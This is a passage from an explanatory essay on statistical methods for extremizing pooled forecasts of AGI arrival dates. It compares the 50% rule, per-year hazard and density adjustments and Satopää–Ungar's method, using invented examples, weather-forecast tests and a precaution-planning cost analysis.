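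The rule never moves the median, so it can only increase confidence in the pool's date for AGI, not make that date earlier or later.

Extremizing does move the mean date, which could mislead people who report means. A log-logistic distribution that starts in mid-2027 passes through all three points of the invented pool. *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction* (2026) derives that the log odds of arrival within t years in such a distribution are β(log t − log α). In this case, the median wait α is 7.5 years and β is 1.26. Extremizing multiplies β by d and does not change α. With d = 2, the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 falls from 5.4% to 0.3%, and the mean date falls from 2058 to 2037. AGI would seem 21 years closer, although half the probability still lies after 2035.

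### Why 50% is an arbitrary baseline for a date

Whether extremizing raises or lowers the chance of AGI can depend on the date chosen by whoever writes the question. In the log-logistic version of the invented pool, the chance of AGI is 45% by 2034 and 54% by 2036. With d = 2, the 45% falls to 41% and the 54% rises to 58%. Given the same forecasters with the same evidence, an organiser who asked about 2034 would conclude that their combined evidence counts against AGI by that date, while one who asked about 2036 would conclude that it counts in favour.

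Evidence about timing usually moves the probability of AGI by each date in the same direction. Someone who learns that a research method works better than expected should raise the chance of AGI by 2030, by 2035 and by 2050. If many forecasters each had a different piece of evidence like this, the whole pooled curve should move earlier. The 50% rule would instead lower the chance of AGI by 2030.

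### A separate baseline for each date

An organiser could instead push each probability away from the baseline that the shared evidence alone implies for that date. With d = 2, this means squaring the pooled odds and dividing by the baseline odds. This often produces a sensible distribution over dates, but it can produce an impossible one.

| | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 50% |
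| Pooled probability | 30% | 32% |
| After d = 2 | 62% | 18% |

The probability that AGI has arrived by a given date can't fall from 62% to 18% as the date gets later. The formula produces this result because the pool is above its baseline at the earlier date and below it at the later one, so extremizing raises the first probability and lowers the second.

To avoid this, the pool's log odds must rise at least (d − 1)/d times as fast as the baseline's, which is half as fast for d = 2 and a fifth as fast for d = 1.25. In the table they rise only 4% as fast, so any factor above about 1.04 fails. Something similar could happen if forecasters expected current methods to produce AGI either within a few years or not for decades. Their pooled curve would be nearly flat in between, while a baseline drawn from general trends kept rising.

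### Pushing the chance for each year

One repair is to extremize each year's conditional probability, which is the chance that AGI arrives that year if it has not arrived before. Any series of these probabilities produces a valid curve, so the organiser can safely push each one away from its own baseline.

In the example above, the pool gives AGI a 2.9% chance of arriving between the two dates if it has not arrived by the earlier one, and the baseline gives 44%. Extremizing with d = 2 lowers the 2.9% to 0.1%, so the curve stays at about 62% instead of falling to 18%.

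A 50% baseline would badly distort the forecast here, because the chance of AGI in any single year is usually small. Suppose the pool gives AGI a 10% chance every year, so the median wait is 6.6 years. Extremizing away from 50% with d = 2 cuts the 10% to 1.2% and lengthens the median wait to 56 years. With monthly instead of yearly steps, the median wait would be more than 700 years. With a baseline of 5% a year, the same rule raises the 10% to about 19% a year, whether the steps are months or years.

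Even with a good baseline, the method can treat a change in which forecaster is probably right as new evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance every year and another gives it 2%. The average of their curves implies an 11% chance in the first year but 4% in the eleventh, because ten years without AGI would make the 20% forecaster less likely to be right. With a baseline of 6% a year and d = 2, the method raises the 11% to 19% and lowers the 4% to 3%, even though neither forecaster's yearly chance changes.

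### Pushing the density

The other repair works with densities. If f is the pool's density and f₀ is the baseline's, the new density is

$$g(t) \propto f_0(t)\left(\frac{f(t)}{f_0(t)}\right)^d$$

The formula gives more weight to dates where the pool's probability is higher than the baseline's, then rescales the whole curve so that it adds up to 100%. A density calculated this way can't be negative, so the cumulative curve can't fall.

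This is a form of what *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) calls generalized multiplicative pooling. The paper shows that multiplying the forecasters' densities and dividing out the extra copies of their common prior is exactly right when their observations are independent given the true answer. If f is the geometric mean of the forecasters' densities, this means setting d to the number of forecasters. If their evidence overlaps, d should be smaller.

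For the pool that rises from 30% to 32%, the density rule gives 49% at both dates, while the yearly method gives 62%. Both curves are valid, but the density rule gives the lower figure because it also boosts the chance of arrival after the later date, where the pool's 68% exceeds the baseline's 50%. The corrected chance of AGI by 2030 can therefore depend on what forecasters said about 2060.

The baseline has an even larger effect. The next table returns to the invented pool, in its log-logistic version, with d = 2.

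| Method | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extremizing | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% rule | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| Density rule, all years equally likely in the baseline | 38% | 82% | 98% |
| Density rule, each doubling of the wait equally likely | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Extremizing against a baseline that treats all years as equally likely nearly doubles the chance of AGI by 2030 and moves the median from 2035 to about 2031, because squaring the density concentrates probability around its peak in late 2028. The other density baseline halves the chance of AGI by 2030, although both baselines sound neutral.

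The late tail can make the calculation fail. Suppose the chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years shrinks like 1/t in the pool and like 1/t³ in the baseline. The densities then shrink like 1/t² and 1/t⁴, and with d = 2 the new density doesn't shrink. Its total is infinite, so it can't be rescaled to 100%. Koliander and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that the ratio of each forecaster's density to the baseline stay bounded. An organiser could also impose a final year, but that choice would largely determine the answer.

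There is little evidence on which value of d to use for densities. Sevilla thought Neyman and Roughgarden's worst-case factor could "plausibly" apply to log densities, but tested it only on yes-or-no questions.

### Pushing the date itself

Satopää and Ungar extremize a single predicted number instead of a curve. Their formula is

$$X^* = \mu_0 + \alpha(\bar{X} - \mu_0)$$

where X̄ is a weighted average of the predictions, μ₀ is the baseline and α is the multiplier. (This α has nothing to do with the median wait above.) They choose the weights, the baseline and the multiplier together, by minimizing the squared error on past problems with known answers.

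They tested the method on simulated predictions from five forecasters. When the forecasters shared no evidence, the best multiplier was 5.01, and extremizing cut the mean squared error of the best weighted average from 0.70 to 0.20. When the forecasters shared a lot of evidence, the best multiplier was 1.30 and the error fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. Their test on statistical models, described earlier, showed a similar but smaller difference.

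In the high-overlap case, the best possible rule for combining the forecasts would have reduced the error to 0.68. One forecaster knew only what all five knew, so this rule added up the other four predictions and subtracted that forecaster's prediction three times. Satopää and Ungar's method can't do this because it doesn't allow negative weights.

Unlike the 50% rule, this method can move the forecast date for AGI earlier or later. The eight median dates that Samotsvety published in January 2023 average 2041. With a multiplier of 1.3, the result is 2038 if the shared evidence alone implies 2050, and 2043 if it implies 2035.

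The Gaussian overlap model shows how badly the 50% rule can fit a date. Suppose the baseline is a normal distribution centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 12 years. Suppose also that twenty forecasters each know 4% of the relevant evidence, any two share half of what they know, and their median dates average 2048.

| Forecast | Median | Standard deviation | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
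| Average of the forecasters' probits | 2048 | 11.8 years | 25% |
| Best use of the forecasts | 2046 | 11.5 years | 30% |
| 50% rule with the model's factor of 1.9 | 2048 | 6.1 years | 9% |

The best correction nearly doubles the median's distance from 2050 but narrows the curve by only 2%. The 50% rule leaves the median unchanged and cuts the width almost in half. Its factor is the one the model gives for a yes-or-no question with a 50% baseline, and here it makes the forecast far too certain about the date. The density rule reproduces the best correction, with d = 1.98, because every distribution in this example is normal.

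Much of the uncertainty about AGI dates should therefore remain after pooling. Samotsvety noted that its forecasts for 2030 depended significantly on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan. Eight forecasters could agree closely on the date of AGI without any of them knowing whether China would do either.

### Long tails and the chance of never

Satopää and Ungar's method needs changes before it can handle AGI dates, because it can produce dates in the past. With a baseline of 2050, an average of 2041 and the multiplier of 5.01 from their simulation, it gives 2005. An organiser can prevent this by extremizing the logarithm of the number of years remaining. This also stops a few very late dates from dominating the average.

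Logarithms don't help with forecasters who think AGI may never arrive, like the two Samotsvety members who named no year by which it would be 90% likely. The group's published mean for the 90% year, 2164, therefore averages only the other six members' dates. Extremizing that average would ignore the two members with the strongest doubts.

The 50% rule keeps "never" in the calculation but makes it less likely in any pool where the chance of AGI ever arriving is above 50%. If the curve levels off at 85%, d = 2 raises that level to 97%. The same factor raises the chance of AGI by 2100 in Samotsvety's pool from 82% to 95%. That is higher than any member's forecast for 2100, and higher than two members' forecasts for AGI ever arriving.

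Organisers can avoid this by asking separately whether AGI will ever arrive and, if so, when. They can then extremize the dates without changing the 85%. The overall median will still move slightly: with d = 2 and a 50% baseline for the dates, it moves to the date when the original curve reached 46%.

### Tests on real distributions

In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan averaged eight predictive distributions for the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport two days ahead, then used 500 days of past data to fit a transformation of the average. The fitted transformation turns probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% into about 15%, 50% and 85%, much like an extremizing factor of 1.25. On 559 later days, it lowered the log score from 2.010 to 1.960. A similar transformation made almost no difference to forecasts of daily stock returns.

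Weather forecasters know a lot about the temperature two days ahead, so their combined evidence can justify a much narrower distribution. In a simulation from the same paper, three forecasters each knew about two-fifths of what determined the outcome, and half of each forecaster's evidence was public. Their individual distributions had standard deviations of about 1.8. The plain average of those distributions had a standard deviation of 1.94, which the best transformation reduced to 1.57. AGI forecasters probably know a much smaller share of what will determine the date.

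Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) ran a test that is closer to AGI forecasting because it involves predicting when something will happen. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, they combined two weather forecasts to predict the date of the first hard freeze at 103 places in Norway and nearby areas. For each prediction, they had only 19 other years of data to estimate how to combine the forecasts. The score in the table is a squared error for the whole curve, and lower is better.

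| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of the probabilities | 0.0723 |
| Weighted average of the probits | 0.0726 |
| The same, with a fitted extremizing factor | 0.0735 |
| The same, with a fitted factor and a fitted shift in the date | 0.0762 |
| Freeze dates from other years, with no forecast | 0.0753 |

For weather forecasts that the researchers had already corrected for known biases, the fitted extremizing factor made the forecasts slightly worse. Adding a fitted shift made them worse than using the historical dates. On the uncorrected forecasts, the factor and the shift both helped.

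Their simulations suggest why the extra settings, a factor and a shift, did badly. With 1,000 years of training data, the plain average was too wide and the method with both settings was well calibrated. With only 20 years, that method's distributions were too narrow. There are no past arrivals of AGI from which to estimate either setting.

### Planning around an early date

An error in the tail matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10 units if AGI arrives by 2030. It is worth taking if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%. A planner would take it at the hypothetical pool's 20%, but not after extremizing that to 6%.

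If 20% is the right probability, skipping the precaution forgoes an expected net benefit of 1 unit. If 6% is right, taking it loses 0.4 units on average. For this precaution, making the tail too thin is therefore more than twice as harmful as making it too wide.

The comparison reverses for less effective precautions. If the precaution prevents a loss of only 6 units, wrongly trusting the thin tail costs 0.2 units, while wrongly trusting the wide tail costs about 0.6. The two mistakes cost the same when the loss prevented is about 7.7 times the precaution's price. Both probabilities lead to the same decision when the loss prevented is less than 5 times or more than about 17 times the price.

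Thin early tails are also a concern because a planner who decided not to prepare can't do so after AGI arrives, whereas one who prepares for AGI by 2030 can stop if it hasn't arrived and lose only what went into the preparation. This difference matters most for precautions that take years to put in place, and much less for ones that a government or company could adopt within weeks.

The late tail affects these planners too. In the invented pool, extremizing by a factor of 2 cuts the chance that AGI arrives after 2050 from 20% to 6%. Someone who trusted the lower figure might abandon a 25-year research programme that would be well worth funding if the chance were 20%.
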